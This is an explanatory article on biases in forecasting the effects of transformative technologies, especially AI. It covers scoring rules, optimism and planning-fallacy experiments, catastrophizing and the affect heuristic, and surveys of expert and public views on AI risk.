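# Biases in forecasting whether transformative technologies turn out good or bad

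## What counts as a biased forecast

New technologies attract forecasts of great benefit and great harm, often from people who know the technology equally well. Some researchers, executives and campaigners expect artificial intelligence (AI) to end diseases and multiply wealth, some expect it to endanger humanity, and others doubt that it will do either. A single wrong forecast does not show that a forecaster is biased, since careful people are sometimes wrong. A bias is an error that leans in one direction across many forecasts, so finding one requires clear claims and a set of outcomes to compare them with.

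### What the camps disagree about

A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do, and when. An effects forecast predicts what the technology will do to people, economies or politics. Public debate often confuses the two. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. They distinguish three stages. First the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it, then people use it widely, and later it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. In American manufacturing,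 sector-wide productivity gains followed the first use of electricity by two to four decades, though software can spread much faster, so the gap need not be as long for AGI.

"Optimistic" and "pessimistic" are also ambiguous when they describe timing, because their meaning depends on whether the speaker wants the technology to arrive. Analysts of technology forecasts commonly call an early date optimistic and a late one pessimistic, but for someone who fears the technology, the early date is the pessimistic one.

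The overall verdict that a technology will turn out good or bad is part forecast and part value judgement. Two people might agree that AI will double output and put a tenth of workers out of a job, and still disagree about whether that is a good outcome. No record of past events can show that either of them is biased in that disagreement. Bias can be shown only in the underlying claims about capability, timing or effects.

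With those claims separated, the camps in the AI debate look like this:

| Camp | How powerful will AI become? | What will its effects be? |
|---|---|---|
| AI boosters | Very powerful | Mostly good |
| AI risk advocates | Very powerful | A serious chance of catastrophe |
| Capability sceptics who expect harm | Much less powerful than boosters and risk advocates expect | Damage from unreliable or misused systems |
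| Capability sceptics who expect little effect | Much less powerful than boosters and risk advocates expect | Little change for good or ill |

Boosters and risk advocates both forecast fast progress in AI capabilities, so if progress stalled, both would have been wrong in the same direction. Fast progress supports both groups against the capability sceptics, but by itself it does not show which group is right about the effects. The table also leaves out the economic sceptics that Sarma and colleagues describe. These sceptics may accept that AGI-level systems will come soon, but they doubt forecasts of the effects because they expect regulation, slow-moving organisations and political opposition to delay the economic consequences by decades.

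The estimates reflect different views of what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found two clusters of belief. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, comparable to other software, while those in the other see future AI as an agent that may escape control, closer to a new species than to a program. The "tool" group knew less of the research on AI safety. Reading that research may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read it, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

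### Bias, scatter and calibration

Forecasts can miss badly without being biased. Statisticians distinguish bias, where errors tend in one direction, from noise, where they scatter in both. Averaging many forecasts reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias they share. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, measured both in forecasts made ten or more years ahead by recording how many years each predicted date missed by, with and without the sign (early or late). Forecasts from scenario exercises missed by 6.7 years on average, but their signed errors averaged only 0.8 years because dates that were too early nearly cancelled dates that were too late. Forecasts based on expert opinion missed by 10 years on average and were biased, with events happening about six years sooner than the experts had predicted, although this figure is based on only 19 events. Timing errors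 can be measured only for events that happened, so the averages exclude forecasts of events that never did, which may be the most exaggerated forecasts.

The usual test for bias in probability forecasts is calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. If it rains on fifty, the forecaster underestimates the chance of rain, at least when giving a 30% chance.

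Calibration is not the whole of accuracy. A forecaster who gave the long-run average every day would be well calibrated and would be of no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score catches both faults. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who said 50% every time would score 0.25. (Some authors double the figure, so that the scale runs from 0 to 2.)

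A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, and forecasters often start from one. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give the annual risk of death in the United States as 1 in 8 million from floods and 1 in 9 million from earthquakes. The quality of a base rate depends on which cases are counted, and that choice is obvious for floods but disputed for AI. Someone who thinks of AI as software will look at the history of software, while someone who thinks of it as a new species will look at what happened to animals when a more intelligent species arrived.

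### An invented example, and three meanings of "symmetric"

Suppose that two of ten new technologies prove harmful. Forecaster A gave each of the ten a 5% chance of causing harm, and Forecaster B gave each a 40% chance. The rate of harm was 20%, so A's probabilities were on average 15 percentage points too low and B's were 20 points too high.

A's Brier score is the average squared gap between A's forecasts and the outcomes. The squared gap is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 for each of the two harmful technologies and (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 for each of the eight harmless ones, so A scores 0.1825. B's squared gaps are 0.36 and 0.16, which gives a score of 0.20. A forecaster who gave every technology the base rate of 20% would have scored 0.16. A's and B's scores exceed that by exactly the square of their lean, which is 0.15² = 0.0225 for A and 0.20² = 0.04 for B.

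The forecasters now act on their forecasts. A harm causes a loss of 10 units, and a precaution costs 1 unit and always prevents the harm. Each forecaster takes the precaution whenever the expected loss (the probability of harm times 10) is more than 1 unit. A expects to lose 0.5 units per technology, so A takes no precautions and loses 20 units when two technologies go wrong. B expects to lose 4 units per technology, so B takes all ten precautions and loses 10 units. The table adds the base-rate forecaster, a second scoring rule and a more expensive precaution.

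| | A (5%) | B (40%) | Base rate (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 15 points too low | 20 points too high | None |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.1825 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Logarithmic score (closer to zero is better) | −0.64 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Loss if a precaution costs 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Loss if a precaution costs 3 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

People who call two camps' biases symmetric may mean that both camps make the same kinds of error. A and B do, because each ignored the base rate and gave the same number to all ten technologies, both dangerous and safe.

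They may instead mean that the errors are equal in size. Here the sizes differ, and which is larger depends on the scoring rule. A does better on the Brier score and B does better on the logarithmic score, which is the average of the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithmic rule penalizes misplaced near-certainty much more heavily, so Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend it for rare disasters. If a forecaster declares something impossible and it then happens, the logarithmic penalty is infinite and no later forecasts can make up for it, while the forecaster can still recover from the Brier penalty.

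Or they may mean that the errors cause equal losses. When a precaution costs 1 unit, B's exaggeration adds no loss, because the base-rate forecaster would have taken the same ten precautions, while A's complacency adds a loss of 10 units. When a precaution costs 3 units, A does no worse than the base-rate forecaster, and B wastes 10 units. The probabilities are the same in both cases, and only the cost of a precaution differs.

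In real disputes, people disagree about the downsides of precaution. Sarma and colleagues describe the argument that governments should prepare for an early arrival of AGI because too little preparation would do far more harm than too much. They also describe the reply that premature regulation can entrench large companies and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. Taken far enough, an appeal to catastrophe could justify almost any amount of precaution. The invented example avoids these problems because its precaution has a known price and always works.

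Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters should state what they believe under a scoring rule that treats over- and underestimates alike, and that policy-makers should weigh the consequences afterwards. They report that some scholars would rather penalize underestimates more heavily for threats to human survival, because missing a disaster does more harm than a false alarm. If officials ignore any risk below 1%, Karger and colleagues would teach the officials rather than change the forecast. This seems right for anyone who wants to measure bias, because a probability that someone has deliberately nudged upwards no longer shows what that person thinks. A government can therefore reasonably act on a danger it considers unlikely without any bias in its forecast.

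These calculations depend on counting all ten technologies. Counting only the two that did harm gives B a Brier score of 0.36 and A one of 0.90, and someone who had predicted certain harm every time would get a perfect score. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes this problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma. Forecasts attract unusual attention only after an extreme event, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic, and giving such events extra weight in scoring distorts the forecasts. Counting only the disasters that never happened likewise gives A a misleadingly good score.

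### Events that happen only once

Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against a set of repeated cases. Suppose one person puts the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 30%. If people are still alive in 2100, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 99% and the second 70%. Survival would then favour the first forecast by a factor of 99 to 70, or about 1.4, which is weak evidence. If people are extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Any list of settled extinction forecasts therefore contains only cases in which people survived, so the lowest probability always scores best, whether or not it was reasonable. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm will also look mistaken on such a list.

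AGI is a less extreme case, since people may well be around to see whether it arrives. But Sarma and colleagues point out that it too is a one-time event, with no resolved forecasts from which to judge anyone's calibration. That leaves only indirect tests, and each has gaps.

The simplest test is consistency. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it does not must add up to one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies this rule to an AI model's forecasts. For instance, it asks the model how likely it is that someone will be revived from long-term cryopreservation (storage of the body at very low temperature) before 2200, and separately how likely it is that no one will. The error is the difference between one and the sum of the two answers, and it can be calculated without waiting until 2200. Karger and colleagues describe a related error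 in human forecasters, who sometimes rate a war in the next three years as less likely than a war in one particular year of the three. Forecasters should also give the same answer when a question is reworded, but in surveys about AI they often do not.

There is some evidence that consistent forecasters are more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that certain consistency checks, especially one on conditional probabilities, correlated strongly with Brier scores across a small set of AI forecasters. Applying this result to people arguing about extinction would be a stretch. Inconsistent forecasts must contain an error somewhere, but consistent forecasts can still be heavily biased. A person who gives doom a 90% chance and survival 10% is consistent, and so is a person who gives them 1% and 99%.

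Accuracy on short-range questions does not seem to predict how alarmed people are about long-run risks. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments) for forecasts about threats to humanity, some due within a few years and others reaching to 2100. When 38 of the 172 questions had settled, the organisers compared each person's accuracy with that person's view of the long-run risks. All of the correlations were close to zero, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

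Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near one. This may be another reason why the short-range record separates the camps so poorly, since outcomes over the next few years cannot distinguish between camps that expect much the same from them.

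As a substitute for the missing outcomes, the tournament also asked people to predict one another's forecasts, which can be checked at once. The hope is that people who understand the other side's reasoning will do this well. The approach has some support on questions with known outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which forecasters rewarded for matching other forecasters were only slightly less accurate than those rewarded for matching the truth, and the difference was not statistically significant. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the fifth of superforecasters in the tournament who best predicted others' forecasts put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, against 7% for the fifth who predicted worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

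These numbers are some evidence for the calmer side, but they don't settle the question. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so when most participants give low estimates, those with high estimates will guess the others' answers badly even if their own view of the risk is correct. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that forecasters may agree because they share a misconception.

The remaining test can be used without a known outcome or a consensus. An experimenter gives two randomly chosen groups the same facts about a technology but varies one detail that has no bearing on its future, such as an arbitrary number that participants see beforehand. If the groups then give different probabilities on average, by more than chance would explain, the irrelevant detail has biased their forecasts. The experiment can show the direction and size of this effect, but not how far either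 group's forecasts are from the truth. The test also depends on everyone accepting that the detail is irrelevant. This is easy to accept for an arbitrary number but harder for the name of the company behind a technology, because the company's safety record may be real evidence about what will happen.

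## Experiments on optimism and catastrophizing

Most experiments on optimism ask people about their own lives, such as whether they will get cancer, be robbed or finish an essay by Friday. Optimism bias means overestimating the probability of good outcomes or underestimating the probability of bad ones. It is hard to measure even for personal outcomes, because nobody knows a person's true risk of cancer. Psychologists get around this by comparing people's answers with those of their peers, by tracking how answers change when people learn new facts, and by using short tasks whose outcomes are known within weeks.

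### Safer than the average person

Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. Overall, the students rated their chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones. Any one student could have been right, since someone who exercises and has no family history of heart disease is less likely than most to develop it. But a group as a whole can't be safer than its own average, so when most of its members claim to be safer than average, some of them seem to be mistaken.

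Later studies commonly asked people to rate their chance of an event on a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). If the average answer for a bad event was below zero, researchers took the group to be optimistic. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain how accurate answers can also produce a negative average. They imagine people who know for certain whether they will get lung cancer, which affects about 6% of people in the UK. Those 6% circle +3. The other 94% circle −1, because they know they won't get the disease but the average person's risk is already low. The average answer is 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76, which the usual analysis would report as optimism although nobody has made a mistake. To bring the average to zero, the future patients would have to circle almost +16, but the scale stops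 at +3.

The same arithmetic makes people look pessimistic about rare good events, because most people will rightly say they are unlikely to experience them. Genuine optimists would say they are likely to. Harris and colleagues cite several studies in which people gave low ratings to rare events and high ratings to common ones, whether the events were good or bad, as the arithmetic predicts. Weinstein's good events included owning a home and living past eighty, which are fairly common. In five studies of their own that controlled for these effects, Harris and colleagues found no remaining optimism. Decades of results from the most widely used method therefore cannot settle whether people are biased, though these findings do not prove that people are unbiased.

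A middle position is that people answering such a question may make a real error of comparison, but not because they wish to feel safe. They may think carefully about their own small chance of catching a rare disease and forget that the average person's chance is just as small.

One field result fits poorly with the purely statistical explanation, which requires that people have, or think they have, information that distinguishes their risk from the average. After a tornado hit Iowa City in 2006, researchers questioned students, other residents and people whose neighbourhoods had been damaged. All three groups thought they were less likely than the average person to be affected in future, both soon after the storm and a year later, according to the magazine Nautilus. People in one city know little that would distinguish their tornado risk from their neighbours', though some may have been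 thinking of a solid house or a good basement.

### How people revise their estimates

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, looked at how people respond to facts about their risks. Nineteen people in a brain scanner considered 80 unpleasant events, such as Alzheimer's disease and robbery. The task runs as follows:

1. The participant estimates the chance that the event will happen to them.
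2. The screen shows how often it happens to people in similar circumstances.
3. In a second session, the participant estimates their own chance again.
4. The researchers calculate how far the estimate has moved, and compare the movements after good news (the event is less common than the participant's estimate) with those after bad news (it is more common).

In the paper's example, participants are shown a 30% risk of cancer. One who first estimated 40% lowers the estimate to 31%, while one who first estimated 10% raises it only to 14%. Fifteen of the 19 participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news. The size of the initial error also predicted the size of the revision about twice as strongly after good news (regression coefficient 0.72) as after bad news (0.33).

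The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. Participants remembered the good and bad figures equally well, and a preference for low numbers could not explain the result because on half of the trials the question was how likely the event was *not* to happen. In the scans, activity in part of the right frontal cortex followed the bad-news errors less closely in people who scored high on a questionnaire about general optimism, although 19 people is a small sample for such a finding.

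### How an unbiased person can look optimistic

Participants see an average figure on the screen but are asked about themselves. Shah and colleagues argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that this mismatch can make people look optimistic when they are reasoning correctly.

Suppose a woman with a good burglar alarm knows, correctly, that her odds of being burgled are half the average. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43.) She first estimates her own risk by halving what she believes the average odds to be, though that belief may be wrong. The screen then shows her that the average probability is 30%. Half of 0.43 is 0.21, which corresponds to a probability of 17.6%, so that is her second estimate, whatever her first was.

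| What she believed the average was | Her first estimate for herself | Average on the screen | How the task classifies the news | Her second estimate | Recorded movement towards the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 30% | Good | 17.6% | 15.7 points |
| 10% | 5.3% | 30% | Bad | 17.6% | 12.4 points |
| 40% | 25.0% | 30% | Bad | 17.6% | −7.4 points |

She has followed the rules of probability exactly, yet she moves 15.7 points after good news and, on average, 2.5 points after news the task classifies as bad. Much of the gap comes from the last row. She thought the average was 40% and learned that it was 30%, which is good news, so she lowered her estimate. But 30% is higher than the 25% she had given for herself, so the task classifies it as bad news and counts her update as a move in the wrong direction. Her updates in the other two rows also differ, even though her belief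 about the average was wrong by 20 points in both.

If her odds were twice the average instead of half, the same reasoning would make her look pessimistic, and if they were equal to the average, the illusion would disappear. The strength of the objection therefore depends on what real participants believe about themselves. Shah and colleagues simulated people whose odds were on average 0.70 times those of the average person. In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) calculated a ratio of 1.12 from real participants' answers, which was not significantly different from 1, and cited another group's data with a ratio of 1.55. An average of ratios is an imperfect guide, because ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equal and opposite but average 1.25 instead of 1.

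### Replies and newer experiments

The more direct reply is to ask participants what they think the average is and classify the news by that. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) varied the definition of good news and found that people still changed their estimates more after good news about themselves. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (Kuzmanovic and Rigoux, 2017) compared real participants with simulated ones that followed the rules of probability, and found the optimistic pattern only in the real ones. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux attribute the pattern to motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it supports a conclusion they want to reach.

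Shah and colleagues also argued that if the method is at fault, people should look pessimistic when the task uses good events, and in their experiments people did. Garrett and Sharot replied that the choice of events had caused this. One question was how likely participants were to receive a present in their lifetime, and someone who answers "almost certain" has little room to go higher after good news. Most of the averages shown to participants in two of the experiments were also low, which leaves more room to move down than up. To test this effect, Garrett and Sharot simulated people who chose a random number between their first estimate and the average they were shown. With the low averages, the simulated people looked optimistic about bad events and pessimistic about good ones in all 1,000 simulated experiments. With averages spread evenly around 50%, a bias appeared only about as often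 as expected by chance.

The simulation explains the apparent pessimism about good events, but it also confirms that a list of mostly rare misfortunes can create false optimism, so results from this task are reliable only if the events are well chosen. Garrett and Sharot ran a new experiment with everyday events in the coming month and balanced averages, and participants favoured good news for both good and bad events. Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, also found optimistic updating in 51 people, using half of Shah and colleagues' events and more evenly sized errors.

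The critics next tested events that nobody much wants or fears. If people still revise their estimates more in one direction than the other for such events, optimism cannot be the reason. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) reported this pattern in *Optimism where there is none*. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, repeated the test with 100 people and events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and found no difference between upward and downward revisions. They also reanalysed Burton and colleagues' data and found a clear effect in the first of four experiments but mostly none in the later ones. When all 500 participants were pooled, one method of analysis gave a significant effect and three others narrowly missed (p-values of 0.06 and 0.07, where 0.05 is the usual threshold), which is weak grounds for saying that there is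 no effect.

The preference for good news also seems to depend on circumstances. In *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 58 people in France outside the pandemic and to 65 others during it. The bias appeared outside the pandemic and faded during it, though these were different people tested at different times. Many studies also exclude people with signs of depression, as Marks and Baines did with nine of their 60 recruits. According to *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, earlier experiments found that 15 patients with major depression responded more to bad news than 14 healthy people did. Optimistic updating about one's own future is therefore probably real, but it is smaller and less universal than popular accounts suggest.

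### The planning fallacy

The evidence is much cleaner for predictions of how long a task will take, because researchers can compare them with how long it actually took. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would hand in their honours theses. Those who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. This average understates the delay because it leaves out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than 30% of the students met their predicted date. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished even by that date.

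The students believed their predictions. In a further experiment, people said they were 74% certain, on average, of finishing a piece of schoolwork by the time they had predicted, but only 37% did, so their confidence was poorly calibrated. Telling some participants in advance that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in 1979 for people's confidence that a project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. When Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting, 71% of their remarks were about plans for the task and only 7% were about how such tasks had gone before. The students could remember past delays but tended to put them down to temporary causes. *Backward planning* lists later studies that found the same tendency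 in personal, academic and work-related tasks. Late, over-budget technology programmes are the best-known large-scale counterpart.

Buehler and colleagues then tested a way to correct the error, using a computer assignment that took about an hour. Some students first recalled when they usually finished such assignments and described how they might finish this one at the usual time. Their predictions were too early by an average of only 0.1 days, compared with 1.3 days for unprompted students, and 60% finished on time instead of 29%. But their predictions still missed in one direction or the other by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 days for unprompted students. The average bias nearly disappeared because some students were now too pessimistic, which offset those who remained too optimistic.

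The direction of the error also depended on who was predicting. When other people estimated how long the unprompted students would take, they said 8.5 days on average, while the students had predicted 5.5 and actually took 6.8. The observers paid much more attention to obstacles and to the students' past records, but they were no more accurate than the students.

### Catastrophizing and negativity bias

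Clinicians use "catastrophizing" for a habit of thought, common in anxiety disorders, in which a person leaps to the worst possible outcome and regards it as unbearable. It can involve two separate errors. An employee whose manager asks for a meeting may think "I'm about to be fired", which probably overrates how likely the bad outcome is. The employee may also think "if I'm fired I'll never work again", which overrates how bad it would be. A therapist would address the first thought by looking at how often such meetings have led to dismissals, and the second by working out what the employee would do next if fired.

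The two errors multiply. If a person believes a loss is three times as likely and three times as large as it really is, the expected loss will seem nine times its true size. A person can also make only one of these errors. For example, someone who is terrified of flying may know and accept the accident statistics.

*Exposing Worry's Deceit* (LaFreniere and Newman, 2020) is the best-known test of whether worries come true. Twenty-nine people being treated for generalized anxiety disorder, a condition marked by persistent and excessive worry, wrote down their worries for ten days and then tracked what happened over thirty days. Inverse reported that 91.4% of the worries did not come true. The most common result for an individual patient was that none of their worries came true.

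That percentage alone is weak evidence that worriers exaggerate, though it is often quoted as proof. A person who worries about things that have a 9% chance of happening should find that 91% of them never happen. The evidence of bias is that the patients' estimates of how likely each worry was to come true were, on average, far higher than the rate at which the worries came true. Patients may also have prevented some of the things they worried about. About one worry in twelve did come true, which is a low rate for everyday troubles but would be alarming for catastrophes.

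The severity of an outcome can also distort its perceived probability, even in people without a disorder. In two of their five studies, Harris and colleagues found that participants gave severe outcomes a higher probability than neutral ones, beyond what the facts supported. This result is hard to reconcile with a general optimism bias, under which the worst outcomes should seem the least likely. It also means that the two parts of catastrophizing are not fully independent, because picturing a terrible outcome may by itself make it seem more likely.

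Negativity bias is the broader tendency for bad events and bad information to affect people more strongly than equally good ones. One example is loss aversion, in which people generally do more to avoid losing a sum of money than to gain the same sum. A person can dread a loss more than they would enjoy an equal gain and still estimate the chances of both correctly. Negativity bias affects forecasts when it changes what people notice and remember, such as when someone judges how common a danger is by how many reports of it they have seen.

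### Hopeful about oneself, gloomy about society

People can be optimistic about their own lives while being pessimistic about everyone else's. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and have believed so for at least 70 years. But when surveys asked people about the current behaviour of those around them, the answers did not get worse over the years. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly about the bad things strangers do, and that memories of bad things in the past fade faster than memories of good ones. Consistent with this explanation, the belief in decline weakened or reversed when people were asked about those they knew personally, or about times before they were born. The study is only indirect evidence about forecasts, because it covers judgements about a past trend and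 people's standards of good behaviour may have changed over that time.

The updating task compares personal and population risks more directly. In their 2014 experiments, Garrett and Sharot also asked people to estimate and revise the risk for the whole population. People again seemed to favour good news, but this time their prior beliefs could explain the difference. A preference for good news remained only for risks to themselves.

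Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025), in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, applied the task to a shared danger. Participants in Germany estimated the likelihood of 20 harmful consequences of climate change, saw the scientific projection for each, and estimated again. A study of 109 people found no significant bias, and slightly more of them favoured bad news than favoured good news. A larger study of 604 people found a small bias towards good news, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Those who showed it most reported slightly less environmentally friendly behaviour four weeks later. The participants were mostly young, educated women, so the results may not hold for everyone. Even so, the preference for good news looks much weaker when the danger is not personal.

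Some of this contrast could arise without any emotion. A guess about a 1% risk can be 30 percentage points too high but at most one point too low, so honest but imprecise guesses about rare risks will tend to be too high on average. Harris and colleagues point out that people can overestimate a rare danger in absolute terms, both for themselves and for others, while still rating themselves safer than average. Their apparent optimism about themselves and apparent pessimism about the world would then come from the same overestimate.

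### From personal risks to a rare collective one

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ from almost all the forecasts in these experiments because the forecasters are often specialists, and the outcome would affect everyone at once and has never happened. Researchers cannot use the comparative method to study these forecasts, since everyone has the same chance of dying in a human extinction. They cannot use the updating task either, because there is no true rate to show participants.

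The planning fallacy seems to transfer best, but only to capability forecasts by the people doing the work. An engineer predicting when their own team will finish a system is in much the same position as a student predicting when a thesis will be done, so it makes sense to ask how accurate the team's earlier predictions were. The finding does not extend to forecasts of a technology's effects or to forecasts by outsiders, who predicted completion dates that were too late in Buehler and colleagues' experiment. It is also unsafe to assume that long-range technology forecasts tend to be too early, since the expert forecasts in Mullins's small sample tended to be too late.

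Experts can be biased even in their own fields. Sharot and colleagues cite research in which financial analysts expected improbably high profits and family lawyers underestimated the harm that divorce does. Both professions regularly see outcomes they could learn from. Someone forecasting a catastrophe that has never occurred gets no such feedback, so any bias is harder to correct, but the lack of feedback does not determine whether that bias is optimistic or pessimistic.

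The clinical findings transfer least to forecasts about technology. LaFreniere and Newman's patients had a diagnosed disorder and were worrying about their own near future, so how often their worries came true is the wrong base rate for concluding that a researcher who warns of a catastrophe is probably wrong. It would be just as mistaken to conclude from the updating task that a person who is not alarmed must be ignoring bad news, since the preference for good news is weak or absent for dangers that everyone shares.

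People may overestimate the probability of a rare and terrible outcome because it is severe, or simply because they are guessing at a small probability. Wishful thinking would lower their estimates. None of these experiments tested forecasts of an outcome that was rare, severe and shared by everyone, so they do not show which effect would be stronger.

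## Experiments on judging a technology's risks and benefits

The more useful people think a technology is, the safer they usually think it is. But knowing how much electricity a nuclear plant produces, for example, barely helps a person estimate how likely it is to have an accident. This matters for the AI debate because judging whether AI will turn out well or badly involves many separate claims, and a mistake about one can affect how people judge the rest.

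### Why people think the technologies they like are safe

In surveys, people tend to rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and fairly low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found this pattern with two measures and linked it to each person's overall opinion of the activity. People who liked an activity rated its risks low and its benefits high.

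Real risks and benefits probably tend to rise together. Governments usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain in use mostly have large benefits. Yet people tend to judge riskier technologies as less beneficial. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, suggested that this happens because people take a mental shortcut. Few people know how risky nuclear power is, but most have a good or bad feeling about it, and they use that feeling to answer questions about both risk and benefit. Psychologists call such a feeling "affect" and call the shortcut the affect heuristic.

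If this is right, reading only about a technology's risks should change what people think of its benefits, and vice versa. To test this, Finucane and colleagues asked just over 200 students in Oregon to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and rate them again. One text described nuclear power's good safety record and the federal inspectors at every plant. Students who read it lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention any benefits.

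Individual students followed the heuristic less consistently than the averages suggest. The texts changed the targeted rating as intended only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

A smaller experiment with 54 Australian students tested whether people rely on the shortcut more when they have no time to think. The students rated 23 items, such as cars and pesticides. Among those with about five seconds per answer, the average correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.37, compared with −0.12 among those who could take as long as they liked. (A correlation of −1 would mean that one rating always falls as the other rises, and 0 would mean no link.)

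In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the text experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how much ratings changed, on the same 10-point scale, for whichever the text did not discuss, risk or benefit.

| Claim in the text | Rating the text did not discuss | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
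| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

The first three results match the prediction, but the last does not. People who learned that a technology is of little use should have come to see it as more dangerous, and they didn't. Warnings also lowered perceived benefits more than promises lowered perceived risks, though the texts may not have been equally forceful. The warning about nuclear power mentioned Chernobyl and waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years, while the promise was about oil imports and economic growth.

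The effect is therefore well established, but its cause is less certain. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original showed that feelings cause it. The original asked how beneficial a technology was "to US society as a whole", and some participants may reasonably have taken that to mean the benefits minus the harms. They would then be correct to give a higher benefit rating after good news about safety.

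### The same link in opinions about AI

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit in opinions about AI. They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, to judge short scenarios such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". The correlation between a person's average ratings of risk and benefit was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. The experts seem to have judged risk and benefit more independently than the public did, though not completely independently.

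The experts who thought the scenarios more likely to happen within ten years tended to rate them as more beneficial (a correlation of 0.40), but their expectations had no significant link to perceived risk. This may be wishful thinking, or people who expect useful results from AI may be more likely to work on it, and a survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Recent experiments on AI bear only indirectly on the affect heuristic. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read five news items about AI threatening human survival, others read about present-day harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about survival raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point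 scale. If they had also spread a general bad feeling about AI, ratings of its capability to cause everyday harms such as job losses should have risen too. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, but when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement, the increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants seem to have learned mainly about the particular danger they read about.

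Even a modest spillover could push boosters and risk advocates towards one-sided judgments. Someone impressed by AI's promise in medicine may start to feel that warnings about AI-designed pathogens are exaggerated, without having learned anything about pathogens. Someone who fears losing control of AI may start to doubt that it will help medicine much. Both inferences are suspect because many of AI's benefits and dangers come from the same capabilities. A system that can design a medicine may also be able to design a poison, so a forecaster who raises their estimate of the benefit should often raise their estimate of the danger too.

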